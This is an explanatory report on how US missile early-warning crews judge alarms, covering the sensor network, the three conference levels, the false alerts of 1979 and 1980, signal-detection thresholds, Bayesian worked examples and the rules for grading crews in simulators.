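# Training early-warning crews to avoid both complacency and overreaction to alarms

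## What a warning crew decides and why most alarms are false

Missile early warning means detecting a ballistic-missile attack soon enough for a government to protect its forces and decide how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union built radar and satellite networks for this purpose during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still run such networks. A *warning crew* consists of the duty officers and operators who work in shifts around the clock, receiving missile-warning data from sensors and computers and judging whether it shows an attack.

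A crew can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning when there is no attack, and a crew that believes one may wake a president for nothing, or worse. A miss is a real attack that nobody reports or that the crew dismisses. Complacency, which means checking less than the situation warrants because one expects nothing to be wrong, makes misses more likely. Overreaction means treating an unconfirmed alarm as real and acting beyond what the evidence supports. Training has to guard against both. Live experience is of limited help because no American crew has ever handled a nuclear missile attack on the country, so crews have learned from live data only through events that were not attacks.

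Much of the record on these crews' training is classified or thin. The public record is fullest for the United States around 1980, because a run of false alerts led the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described the whole chain from the satellites to the president and counted how often crews had to judge a possible attack. Officials who take assessments from language models must now also decide when to believe a computer's output.

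### From the sensors to the command posts

American missile warning began with radar. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, reports that by the early 1960s the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of large north-facing radars, could give about 15 minutes of warning. At the end of that decade the United States was preparing to deploy satellites with infrared sensors, which detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. The satellites extended the warning to 25 to 30 minutes. In 1972 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command, began linking the separate systems into one computer network at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado.

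By 1980 the radars in that network covered several approaches to the continent. BMEWS, with sites in Greenland, Alaska and England, would be the first to detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from the Soviet Union. Pave Paws, a set of newer radars on the east and west coasts, covered launches from submarines, and two older radars in Florida did the same for the Gulf of Mexico. PARCS, in North Dakota, would detect ICBMs only near the end of their flight. Cobra Dane, on the Alaskan island of Shemya, tracked Soviet missile tests and could also give early warning.

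According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites should detect a real attack first, shortly after launch. Pave Paws should then detect submarine missiles within minutes, BMEWS detect ICBMs several minutes after that, and PARCS respond last.

A warning satellite detects the infrared radiation of a burning motor, while a radar tracks a solid object in flight. Checking a warning with two sensor types that detect different physical effects is called dual phenomenology, and the senators described it as a fundamental feature of the American design. It helps because the two types make different mistakes. Sunlight that resembles a missile's exhaust to an infrared sensor returns no radar echo, and an old rocket body that returns a clear radar echo has no burning motor for the satellite to detect. An Air Force officer explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) that no significant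 action normally followed a satellite detection until another source verified it, except when there was "early, substantial single-source evidence".

The order in which sensors report helps a crew judge whether an alarm is real. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon's command centre convened an emergency conference at 4:42 in the afternoon because data from PARCS indicated a possible attack. Seven minutes later NORAD had found a computer error in the PARCS system. Odom (1978), military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, judged in *Daily Report Item*, a note to Brzezinski, that an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning. PARCS is near the end of the warning sequence, so the satellites and BMEWS should have detected a real attack long before PARCS did.

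Four command posts received the warning data. NORAD's post in Cheyenne Mountain assessed whether North America was under attack. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had its post at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) at the Pentagon supported the president, the defense secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its alternate was at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

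The data took two routes to these posts, which affected what a crew could check. Satellite and Pave Paws data went straight to all four posts, and NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of submarine-missile attacks. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD. Data from all other sensors, including BMEWS, went only to NORAD, which processed it and passed on the results.

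Much of the evidence therefore had to pass through NORAD's computers. The General Accounting Office, the auditing agency of Congress, examined them after the false alerts. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), divided the computer system into three parts: one for communications, one for missile-warning and other command data, and one for tracking objects in space. The auditors called the communications part the most critical element because that part controlled all traffic in and out. They also noted that NORAD had to give the president, the defense secretary and the commander of SAC a real-time "confidence assessment" along with its warning messages.

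### Three conferences and the minutes available

Whenever data was threatening or ambiguous, the four command posts assessed it in a formal telephone conference. The conferences had three levels, each with more senior people than the one below.

Duty officers routinely handled Missile Display Conferences. In the procedure the magazine article describes, the NORAD command director contacted the sensor sites to find out whether a launch was a valid threat, while the NMCC opened the conference with NORAD and SAC. The command director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged that the data showed whether there was a threat.

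If he saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It brought in more senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to determine the nature of the threat and direct first steps to help forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off. If the threat persisted, the last step was a Missile Attack Conference, which brought in the president.

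Hart and Goldwater counted how often each happened over eighteen months.

| Conference | What it was for | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | Events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, and changes to the sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display, possible threat | Judging whether a detection threatened North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | Determining the nature of a threat and protecting forces | 2 | 2 |
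| Missile Attack | Bringing in the president when a threat persisted | 0 | 0 |

No Missile Attack Conference had ever taken place. Duty officers took part in about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. The senators gave no reason for the rise. Possible threats came about once every five days in 1979 and more than once every three days in 1980. Of the 147 possible threats in the period, four led to a Threat Assessment Conference: a decaying rocket body that a radar mistook for a submarine-launched missile, simulated data that entered the live NORAD computer, a Soviet training launch with an unusual flight path, and a faulty computer chip.

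Sources do not all agree on the counts. The GAO auditors listed a fifth Threat Assessment Conference, on 6 June 1980, when the faulty chip produced false data again. The Senate figure is probably right, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum sent to Brzezinski that day, noted that the crews had contained the incident below that level. The period 1979–1980 was not unusual for such conferences, since the PARCS error of June 1978 had caused the third one of that year.

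The crews had very little time for any of this. An ICBM from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine near the coast took much less. Hart and Goldwater warned that the full system might be available only briefly, because submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning to report a submarine launch off Oregon. The report came from the radar that had detected the rocket body. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he later told Brzezinski the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

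*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, gives a minute-by-minute schedule for a Russian ICBM attack. It covers a later period, and no public document gives such a schedule for 1980. A satellite detects the launch within a minute. By four minutes after launch, the early-warning teams must give an initial report of no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. If they report medium or high, officials notify the president, and at about nine minutes the commander of US nuclear forces begins to brief him on the threat and the response options. BMEWS radars detect the missiles between ten and fifteen minutes after launch. The president must choose by about minute seventeen if American missiles are to leave before the warheads land.

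In this schedule the crew states its confidence at least six minutes before a BMEWS radar can check the satellite reports. For an ICBM attack, the four-minute grade therefore rests on infrared data and whatever the crew knows about the pattern of launches and the political situation. Dual phenomenology still protects the president's decision, but the radar evidence arrives after the telephone call that begins the process. People at the sensor sites also grade their evidence. According to the 1985 article, the Pave Paws operator sent a personal judgment of confidence in a report's validity along with the track data.

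SAC also had to make a decision that could not wait for any of this. In the 1950s and 1960s it kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 the bombers stood on the ground, where incoming missiles could destroy them. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memorandum (Brown 1980, in *False Missile Alerts*) that the bombers' alert status therefore had to go up on any indication of missile warning, however unlikely an attack might look in retrospect. Crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines on evidence that would never have justified a call to the president. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice as prudent and reversible. They also recommended keeping the people who judged whether the country was under attack separate from those who responded to it.

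### Where false alarms come from

Most alarms are false partly because of the physics of the sensors. A satellite triggers the warning process when it detects an infrared signature that resembles those of Soviet missiles, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground have similar signatures. Radars have similar problems. In 1960, a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which generated a report of a missile attack.

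Other alarms come from real missiles. The Soviet Union launched missiles for tests and training every year, and the warning network correctly detected them. Brown told Carter that duty officers quickly dismissed most of these launches because the tracks generally pointed in a harmless direction, but a few lasted long enough or looked odd enough for SAC to take precautions. Early in flight, a missile's course is consistent with a range of impact points, which warning officers call a threat fan. If the fan touches North America, the crew faces a possible threat even though the missile will fall in a test range.

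Equipment faults were much rarer than physical detections, but they produced the two most serious alerts of the period, because a computer fault can display an attack of any size. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that a computer or a piece of communications equipment transmitted false information perhaps two or three times a year. They were estimating, because nobody had kept records of such events before June 1980.

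Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but this would increase the risk of missing a launch. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". The same balance appears in official doctrine thirty years later. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the successor to SAC in nuclear matters (NUDET stands for nuclear detonation). The instruction divides warning into three tasks: detecting an event against background noise such as aurora and solar glare, discriminating between threatening and harmless events, and notifying the command centres. According to the instruction, each task has a rate of anomalous reports that operators can adjust but never bring to zero.

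### One threshold, two errors

The 2011 instruction also defines two ways an operator can fail. A "false report" is the release of a missile report for an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria. A "mission failure" occurs when no operator releases a report for an event that met the criteria. An operator could avoid all false reports by releasing nothing, or all mission failures by releasing everything. Between these extremes, the balance of the two errors depends on the response threshold, which is the strength of evidence at which a person or system declares an alarm real.

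Raising the threshold for declaring an attack reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose a display gives every event a score. Scores for harmless events average 0 and scores for attacks average 3, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A crew that declares an attack at any score above 1 will misjudge about 16% of harmless events and miss about 2% of attacks. With a threshold of 2, it will misjudge about 2% of harmless events and miss about 16% of attacks. With a threshold of 3, it will misjudge only about one harmless event in 700 but miss half of all attacks.

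The only way to reduce both errors at once is to move the two curves further apart. If a better sensor, or a crew better at reading the display, raised the average score of an attack from 3 to 4, a threshold of 2 would give about 2% of each error. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, treats the observer's ability to tell signal from noise separately from the point at which the observer says "signal". This matters a great deal for training because a course that makes crews more sceptical of alarms may only move the threshold, which reduces overreaction but increases misses. Such a course would look like a success on a test that records only false alarms.

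Where should the threshold sit? The answer depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm and on how bad each error would be. Let p be the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs before anyone considers the alarm; here it is the probability of an attack on a given day. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. The best policy is to declare an attack when

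likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The rule comes from comparing the expected value of each choice. Let q be the probability of an attack given the evidence the crew has seen. Declaring an attack brings the value of a hit with probability q and the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − q. Staying silent brings the cost of a miss with probability q and the value of a correct rejection with probability 1 − q. Declaring is better when q × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − q) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm). By Bayes' theorem, which updates a probability on new evidence, q / (1 − q) equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by p / (1 − p). Substituting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule.

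The first bracket is very large when attacks are rare. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the crew weighs both errors equally, the evidence must be about a million times more probable under attack than under peace. On the made-up display, where attacks score 3 on average, a likelihood ratio of a million corresponds to a score of about 6.1, which only about one attack in 1,000 would reach. A perfectly rational crew with only that display would miss nearly every attack and would look complacent, even though no one had been lazy.

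The second bracket can lower the threshold, but its value depends on the action. Starting bomber engines for nothing wastes some fuel and disturbs the crews' sleep, while failing to start them could mean losing the bombers. Brown's policy of reacting to any indication fits the rule, since a false alarm does little harm and the threshold is therefore low. Launching missiles in retaliation needs a higher threshold, because a launch on a false warning would start a nuclear war. The three conferences can be read as a series of such thresholds, with stronger evidence required for each step as the harm from a mistake grows.

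Commanders also set the threshold differently for different wars. The 2011 instruction describes a policy of "assured" warning for short-range missiles in a regional conflict, where flight times are so short that commanders prefer a fast report to an unambiguous one and accept more false reports. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. It also requires operators in peacetime to take two separate actions to release a missile report from the regional system, as a guard against slips, but allows a site commander to reduce this to one in a crisis or war.

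### A worked example

This rough numerical example uses counts from 1979, when crews evaluated 78 possible threats, none of which was an attack. That is an average of 0.214 false alarms a day (78 divided by 365). The other figures are hypothetical because the sensors' true performance is secret and nobody can measure the probability of a nuclear attack.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million and satellites detect 99% of attacks. Suppose also that a radar, working independently, detects 95% of attacks and wrongly confirms one in every 10,000 of the satellites' false alarms. Over a million such days, or about 2,700 years, we would expect one attack.

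1. One attack occurs, and the satellites detect it with 99% probability, which gives 0.99 true alarms on average.
2. The satellites also produce about 214,000 false alarms. A satellite alarm on its own is therefore real about once in 216,000 times.
3. The radar confirms 95% of the true alarms, which leaves 0.94.
4. The radar wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of the false alarms, which leaves about 21.
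5. Of roughly 22 confirmed alarms, 0.94 are real. That is about 4%.

The last figure is the predictive value, the probability that an alarm is true given that it has sounded. It is easy to confuse with the reliability of the sensors. Both sensors here are excellent and both indicate that missiles are on the way, yet the chance that they are right is one in 24. The radar has raised the odds that the alarm is true by a factor of 9,500, but those odds started so low that the alarm is still probably false.

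Two independent sensors would also rarely confirm a false alarm. With 78 alarms a year and one wrong confirmation in 10,000, a crew would see a confirmed false alarm about once every 128 years. A low predictive value means that a confirmed alarm in quiet times, though rare, is still more likely to be a mistake than a war.

The same alarm is more likely to be real during a severe crisis. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a day and nothing else changes, a million such days would contain 1,000 attacks. Satellites and radar together would confirm about 940 of them, and there would still be 21 confirmed false alarms. A confirmed alarm would then be about 98% likely to be real, even though the evidence on the crew's screens would be the same as before.

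The difference between 4% and 98% comes from a person's judgement, not a sensor reading, that in this crisis the probability of an attack on any day was one in 1,000. If the real figure were one in 100,000, still ten times higher than in quiet times, a confirmed alarm would be about 30% likely to be real, and a crew that felt almost certain would be wrong more often than right. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, for instance because the other side is exercising its missile forces. With ten times as many false alarms, the 98% falls to about 81%.

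The example also shows a drawback of dual phenomenology. Satellites alone miss 1% of attacks, but if the crew refuses to declare an attack until the radar confirms it, the crew misses about 6%, because the radar fails to detect some of the attacks that the satellites detected. The crew also loses time waiting for the radar while the missiles fly. The 1985 article therefore makes an exception when satellites register hundreds of launches from known missile fields, since requiring radar confirmation even then could cause the crew to miss a real attack.

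Applying the decision rule to these numbers shows why SAC could start engines on evidence that should not persuade a president to launch missiles. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, acting would require a likelihood ratio of about a million. A satellite alarm in quiet times has a ratio of about 5, so it justifies an action only if a miss is more than about 216,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That is at least arguable for starting the engines of aircraft that could otherwise burn on the runway. After radar confirmation, the likelihood ratio is about 44,000 and the required factor drops to about 23. Launching missiles would then be justified only if failing to launch in time were more than about 23 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

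### When two sensors share a fault

In this example, the radar's confirmation is so informative only because the two sensors err independently. If one cause can make both falsely report an attack, the radar's agreement provides much less information. Suppose a small share of false alarms comes from a common fault that always makes the radar appear to confirm the satellites, and the other numbers stay the same.

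| Evidence | Chance the alarm is real, quiet times | Chance the alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| Satellites and radar, no shared faults | 4% | 98% |
| Satellites and radar, 1 false alarm in 1,000 from a shared fault | 0.4% | 80% |
| Satellites and radar, 1 false alarm in 100 from a shared fault | 0.04% | 30% |

If a shared fault causes one false alarm in 100, which is less than one event a year at the 1979 rate, the radar's confirmation multiplies the odds of attack by about 94 instead of 9,500. Even a radar that made no errors of its own would barely change the last row of the table, because almost all wrong confirmations would come from the shared fault.

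Some shared causes of false alarms lie outside the equipment. A Soviet test missile has a burning motor and returns a radar echo, so satellite and radar will both correctly detect it, but their agreement doesn't show where it is going. Dual phenomenology helps keep a crew from mistaking other things for missiles. To tell that a real missile is on a harmless course, the crew must track it until the threat fan narrows, which takes time.

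People can be a shared cause too. Under the 1985 procedure, the NORAD command director contacted the sensor sites as soon as a launch appeared. An operator who already knows that the satellites have reported an attack may be influenced by that when interpreting a doubtful radar return, so a rating of "medium" or "high" may partly reflect the satellite report.

In 1980, the most dangerous common point of failure was the route through Cheyenne Mountain. BMEWS data reached SAC and the Pentagon only after NORAD's computers had processed it, and NORAD's analysis of satellite data travelled through the same communications system. A fault there could make another command post's displays show an attack that no sensor had detected. Both the November 1979 alert, caused by simulated data, and the June 1980 alert, caused by a failed chip, began inside that system. SAC and the NMCC also received satellite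 and Pave Paws data on lines that did not pass through NORAD, so their duty officers could check NORAD's displays against data that a fault in Cheyenne Mountain could not corrupt.

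## How warning crews were drilled to treat anomalous data

Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter in 1980 that false warnings were virtually inevitable. According to the National Security Archive, he pointed to "human safeguards" that would keep them from getting out of control, meaning duty officers who could deal with anomalous data. Data is anomalous when a warning indication fits neither a known harmless event nor an expected attack. It is much easier to find out what these officers did in an emergency than how they were trained. The Air Force does not appear to have published a syllabus, simulator script or score sheet for any Cold War warning crew. The public evidence from that period consists mainly of an official history of the BMEWS radars, one technician's memoir, the Senate report, and material on missile launch crews, a different group. The detailed public rules on training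 and grading date from 2025 and 2026.

### What the first crews learned from false alarms

The BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 1 October 1960. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the main contractor, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), ran the site with about 700 of its own staff until January 1962. NORAD's staff in Colorado Springs judged the warnings. Their display showed calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next missile would land, the operating status of each radar site and any signs of jamming.

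Each search radar at Thule sent out two fixed fans of energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. At a range of 1,000 kilometres, the fans were about 60 kilometres apart, a distance a climbing missile would cover in well under a minute. Three kinds of false alarm soon reached NORAD.

| Cause | What NORAD's staff received | Reason to doubt it | Remedy |
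|---|---|---|---|
| The rising moon, 5 October 1960 | The highest alarm level, from the lower fan and 20 minutes later the upper | The computer predicted no impact | Engineers kept moon echoes out of the computer |
| Vehicles and test equipment near the antennas | Reports from one fan only | A missile would cross both fans | Suppressors on vehicles; test generators confined to screened rooms |
| Satellites and their fragments | Reports from both fans, at Thule and in Alaska | Not recorded | A modification in July 1961 |

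The 20-minute climb between the fans was also far too slow for a missile. But this was little use as a check, because BMEWS might give as little as 15 minutes of warning and an officer would have needed longer than that to notice the slow climb.

Ray mentions no course that taught NORAD's staff these signs, so they may have worked them out on duty. Whenever engineers removed a cause of false alarms, later crews could no longer learn from it on live equipment.

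The only first-hand account of schooling is *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by an RCA technician. In early 1961 McManus joined a class of about 20 men in New Jersey who were training to run the automatic equipment that monitored the condition of Thule's tracking radar. They studied transistor and logic circuits and binary arithmetic. RCA cut the course from about two months to about six weeks because the radar was about to be installed. McManus wrote from memory three decades later and warned readers to expect inaccuracies. He maintained equipment and did not judge warnings, but a duty officer who suspected a radar fault would have depended on people with his training.

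### Qualification and the simulator

The training of missile launch crews is better documented and shows the Air Force's general method. University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes how new crew members took a course at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then practised in a launch-centre simulator at their unit until they could pass a "certification ride", which tested every required skill. Graduates then briefed the operations commander face to face, and the commander certified them fit for alert duty.

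Launch crews continued to practice afterwards, with training and evaluations once or twice a month, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*. Crews at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota typically spent one to two and a half hours in the simulator per training session, and they received a score in evaluations. Air Force Global Strike Command (2025) now requires at least 16 simulator hours a quarter, a little over one hour a week, with at least eight of them in realistic scripted scenarios.

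No comparable figure is public for warning crews, whose work is harder to mark than a launch crew's. Once a launch crew has a valid order, it must carry out a known procedure correctly, and an instructor can check each step. A warning crew must decide what the data means, and two competent officers could reasonably differ over a faint track.

By the 1990s, Air Force Space Command ran both the warning sensors and the nuclear missiles, and all its new officers took the same 10-week introduction before specialising, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Command's New Way of Training*. The Air Force later built a trainer at Buckley in Colorado for the crews of its infrared warning satellites. Sentinel Colorado's *Block 10 training chief goes from aircraft to spacecraft* describes a copy of the operations floor that combines simulated data from several sensors in different places.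 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Studious SBIRS* reported when the trainer opened that instructors could load a variety of scenarios for crews of 26 operators.

The 12th Space Warning Squadron, a unit of American and Canadian personnel, operates the radar at Pituffik Space Base (called Thule until 2023) and trains its crews there on their own simulator. In an official video, *12th Space Warning Squadron Training Simulator B-roll* (Bunn and Honnick, 2022), a facilitator runs launch simulations while one officer and one enlisted member practise verifying and reporting detections. *12 Space Warning Squadron personnel run through a training scenario* (DVIDS, 2022), which the military's media service filmed a month later, describes a three-person crew, as does the unit's current fact sheet, *12th Space Warning Squadron* (Buckley Space Force Base). None of these sources explains the difference,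 but the third member may not have taken part in the first video's drill.

*Atop the world, a continuous eye on missiles 'launched in anger'*, Dickson's account of a visit to Thule for the newspaper Stars and Stripes around 2014, describes what operators there saw. Computer algorithms filtered out objects whose size and speed showed they were harmless, because the radar could pick up a flock of geese. A possible missile appeared as a yellow line showing where the object had come from, where it was and where it was heading. Operators sent that information to Cheyenne Mountain for assessment.

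*12th Space Warning Squadron*, a caption to another official video, describes simulator cases ranging from faulty circuits to multiple launches (Honnick, 2022). The range is sensible, since practising only on attacks would teach a crew to report everything, and practising only on faults would teach it to explain everything away. The captions do not show how often each case comes up or how the facilitator scores the response.

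Live duty seems to offer little practice with surprises. Dickson reports that 98% of the staff's work was tracking objects in orbit. The squadron's operations officer, Major Chris Castle, told him, "To my knowledge, we've never detected something we didn't know was coming." Russia's test launches did not surprise the crews because American intelligence knew of them in advance. Castle cannot have known about every shift since 1960, but if he was broadly right, Thule operators can expect to see an unexplained missile track only in the simulator.

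### Working through an odd indication

No published checklist gives the order of the crews' checks, but accounts from several decades describe the checks themselves. Suppose a display at SAC's command post shows an unexpected missile launch.

The equipment is the quickest thing to check. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message over the circuits that would carry a real warning. The message was formatted as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A duty officer who was still receiving it knew that the line worked. The message could not be used to confirm that the numbers were right, because a fault that changed a zero looked like an attack. NORAD's officers also had the status of each radar site on their displays from the start.

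The next step is a call to the sensor site, which the 1985 procedure assigned to NORAD's command director. Operators there could compare the object with the catalogue of known satellites and debris. Bollinger's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS)*, which describes the radars in the 1990s, lists reporting every object as either "correlated" or "unknown" among their functions. An unknown object on a path towards North America was much more serious than an old rocket body that appeared when expected.

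Until June 1980, the SAC officer had orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. After that month's false alerts, SAC told him to first compare his direct sensor display with NORAD's under most conditions. This comparison could expose a fault in NORAD's computers but not a sensor error, because both displays might rest on the same satellite detection. Exposing a sensor error required dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation from a second type of sensor.

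The officer would then compare the pattern with an expected attack. Satellites should report before radars, the number of missiles should make sense, and tracks should lead back to places where an enemy has launchers. In June 1980, officers rejected the data partly because it followed no logical sequence. This check depends on what crews expect, which they can learn only from designed exercises. The best public evidence that NORAD had large simulated attacks to work with is an accident in November 1979, when simulated data entered its live system. Newspapers blamed a misplaced training tape, but the National Security Archive traces the alert to software that simulated a Soviet attack.

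Finally, the crew has to state its confidence. Blair's schedule allows four minutes from launch, but the satellite may take one minute to detect the missile, leaving about three for all the checks. Very little else is public about the time limits that trainers enforce. In its outline of the 2011 Strategic Command instruction, the Nautilus Institute identifies the office of a missile-warning functional manager as important for ensuring that units meet performance standards. The Space Force requires evaluators to write any time standard into the test script, but its general rules contain no figure in seconds.

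Three minutes is enough for a phone call and a look at a second display if both give clear results. If the site does not answer, or the second sensor shows a weak return, the officer must decide whether to make another check in the time left or report "medium" immediately.

### How an evaluator scores the crew

The U.S. Space Force's *Spacecrew Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2025) governs how crews are graded in units designated by a separate memorandum. An evaluator works from a script that lists the system's starting condition, the simulated inputs and the expected responses. If the simulator cannot reproduce an event realistically, the evaluator gives the crew a card describing it.

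The evaluator grades each task Q (meets standards), Q- (marginal, but without harm to the mission) or U (unsatisfactory). Each person then receives an overall rating, even if the whole crew took the test together:

- Q1, highly qualified
- Q2, qualified
- Q3, unqualified

A crew member who receives a U (unsatisfactory) on a single critical task is rated Q3 (unqualified). They may then perform mission duties only with an instructor until they meet the squadron commander's requirements, and they cannot score above Q2 on the repeat test. A first qualification must test at least 75% of the critical tasks for the position. Everyone must take a new check within 12 months.

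Two of the evaluation rules suit the handling of anomalous data because they reward operators for doubting their first reading. An operator who makes a small error and promptly corrects it can still meet the standard. One who identifies an error in the debriefing before the evaluator does, and understands its cause, needs no further remedial action for it.

It is less clear whether the grades weigh misses and false reports equally. The rules define a critical task as one that leads directly to "mission failure" if done wrong. In the 2011 instruction, "mission failure" covers a miss but not a false report. If the warning units use the term that way, a miss would lead directly to a Q3, but a false report might not. Crews would then have a reason to lower their response threshold. The Space Force leaves such details to manuals for individual systems, such as Combat Forces Command's *RG-1* (2026),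 but no equivalent for the warning radars appears to be public.

Attacks are also far more common in tests than on live duty, and the evaluator must tell crews in advance that they are under evaluation. In the made-up display, harmless events average a score of 0 and attacks average 3. If half the events in a session are attacks and both errors lose the same marks, a trainee does best by declaring an attack at any score above 1.5, and will misjudge about 7% of each kind of event. An officer who used that threshold on live duty would have declared attacks in about five of the 78 possible threats of 1979. An officer who used the quiet-night threshold of 6.1 in the test would miss almost every simulated attack and fail.

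A good simulator score shows that a crew can tell attacks from harmless events and follow the procedure, but not what threshold the crew will use on an ordinary night. One test also cannot show whether a crew's confidence grades are accurate. An evaluator can check "medium" against the answer in the script, but would need dozens of cases to find out how often this crew's "medium" turns out to be an attack.

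Evaluators may present up to three simultaneous problems, but should not add an unrelated one while the crew is handling several inputs. If the simulator malfunctions and produces an unrelated indication that interferes with the crew's work, the event is invalid and the evaluator records no error. This is fair to the person taking the test, but it means the score excludes the crew's response to an unplanned fault, which is what duty officers faced in June 1980.

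### What a checklist can and cannot cover

A checklist helps people do the same things in the same order when they are tired or frightened. It keeps a crew from forgetting to call the sensor site, and it spreads the lessons of one shift to all the others. It also simplifies scoring, because an evaluator can see whether the operator completed each step in time. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack, though they doubted anyone could write one for every scenario.

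Checklists work less well when the checks disagree. An officer can follow one to compare the satellite with the radar, but how much a missing radar echo should count depends on whether the radar could have detected the missile yet, how reliable it has been that night and how likely an attack was beforehand. A checklist can include fixed rules for some of this, such as ignoring the absence of a BMEWS echo until the missile is due in the radar's coverage, but the probability of an attack that day is harder to write down.

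The U.S. Space Force tries to teach this kind of judgement after basic qualification. Under its *Ready Spacecrew Program, Training* (2026), new crew members first learn the standard procedures in a classroom and on equipment that mirrors the real system. Advanced training then teaches them to identify possible hostile activity and to diagnose related equipment problems or environmental effects, so that they can respond rapidly to "novel situations". Qualified crews repeat selected tasks during the year, and instructors may push them in advanced scenarios until they fail. Failing the mission in such a scenario is not by itself a reason for corrective action, so instructors can present ambiguous cases without putting a crew member's qualification at risk.

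Under the same instruction, however, units must limit advanced training strictly to "specific and realistic threats or vulnerabilities". That keeps instructors from wasting time on far-fetched cases, but it also favours problems already identified. According to Honnick's caption, the Thule simulator offered "every possible scenario", but no script writer can anticipate them all. A simulator built early in 1961 might have included the moon and passing vehicles, and its trainees might have learned that a report from only one fan was false. That lesson would not have helped them recognise the next false alarms, which came from satellites that crossed both fans.

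## What crews did during the false alerts of 1979 and 1980

Simulator scores leave out unplanned faults, so evidence of how crews handled them has to come from live duty. Between November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers sent false attack data to the command posts on four days, and duty officers had to work out that no missiles were coming. These incidents severely tested whether crews would overreact, and they can show how crews reached their judgement. But every alarm was false, so a crew that dismissed everything would have been right each time, and the incidents cannot show whether the same people would have recognised an attack. Most accounts also come from officials who were reassuring a president or a Senate committee.

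### Simulated missiles on live displays

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays in Cheyenne Mountain and, automatically, at the other command posts. According to the US Space Force, a test of new software had called for simulating a world war on an off-line backup system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Brown's account of what followed. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the data was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon's senior duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites, which were working normally, had detected no launches, and that working radars showed no trace of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Brown told President Carter that the crews had conclusively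 ruled out an attack in under six minutes. By then, according to the National Security Archive, NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

Sources disagree about what NORAD concluded after eight minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to assess with confidence that no attack was under way. The headline of another National Security Archive posting says NORAD concluded at eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". The headline is probably wrong, perhaps because someone dropped a "no". A finding that missiles were on the way should have led to a Missile Attack Conference, and nobody convened one. NORAD officers also later told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset, and in Brown's account the crews rejected the attack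 after six minutes. Both times may be right if the conference that was held reached its view first and NORAD issued its formal assessment afterwards.

The crews rejected the attack warning without knowing what had caused it. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force chief of staff the following March that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and that he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers could not have diagnosed the computer before the missiles were due to land, but they could establish in a minute that no sensor supported the display.

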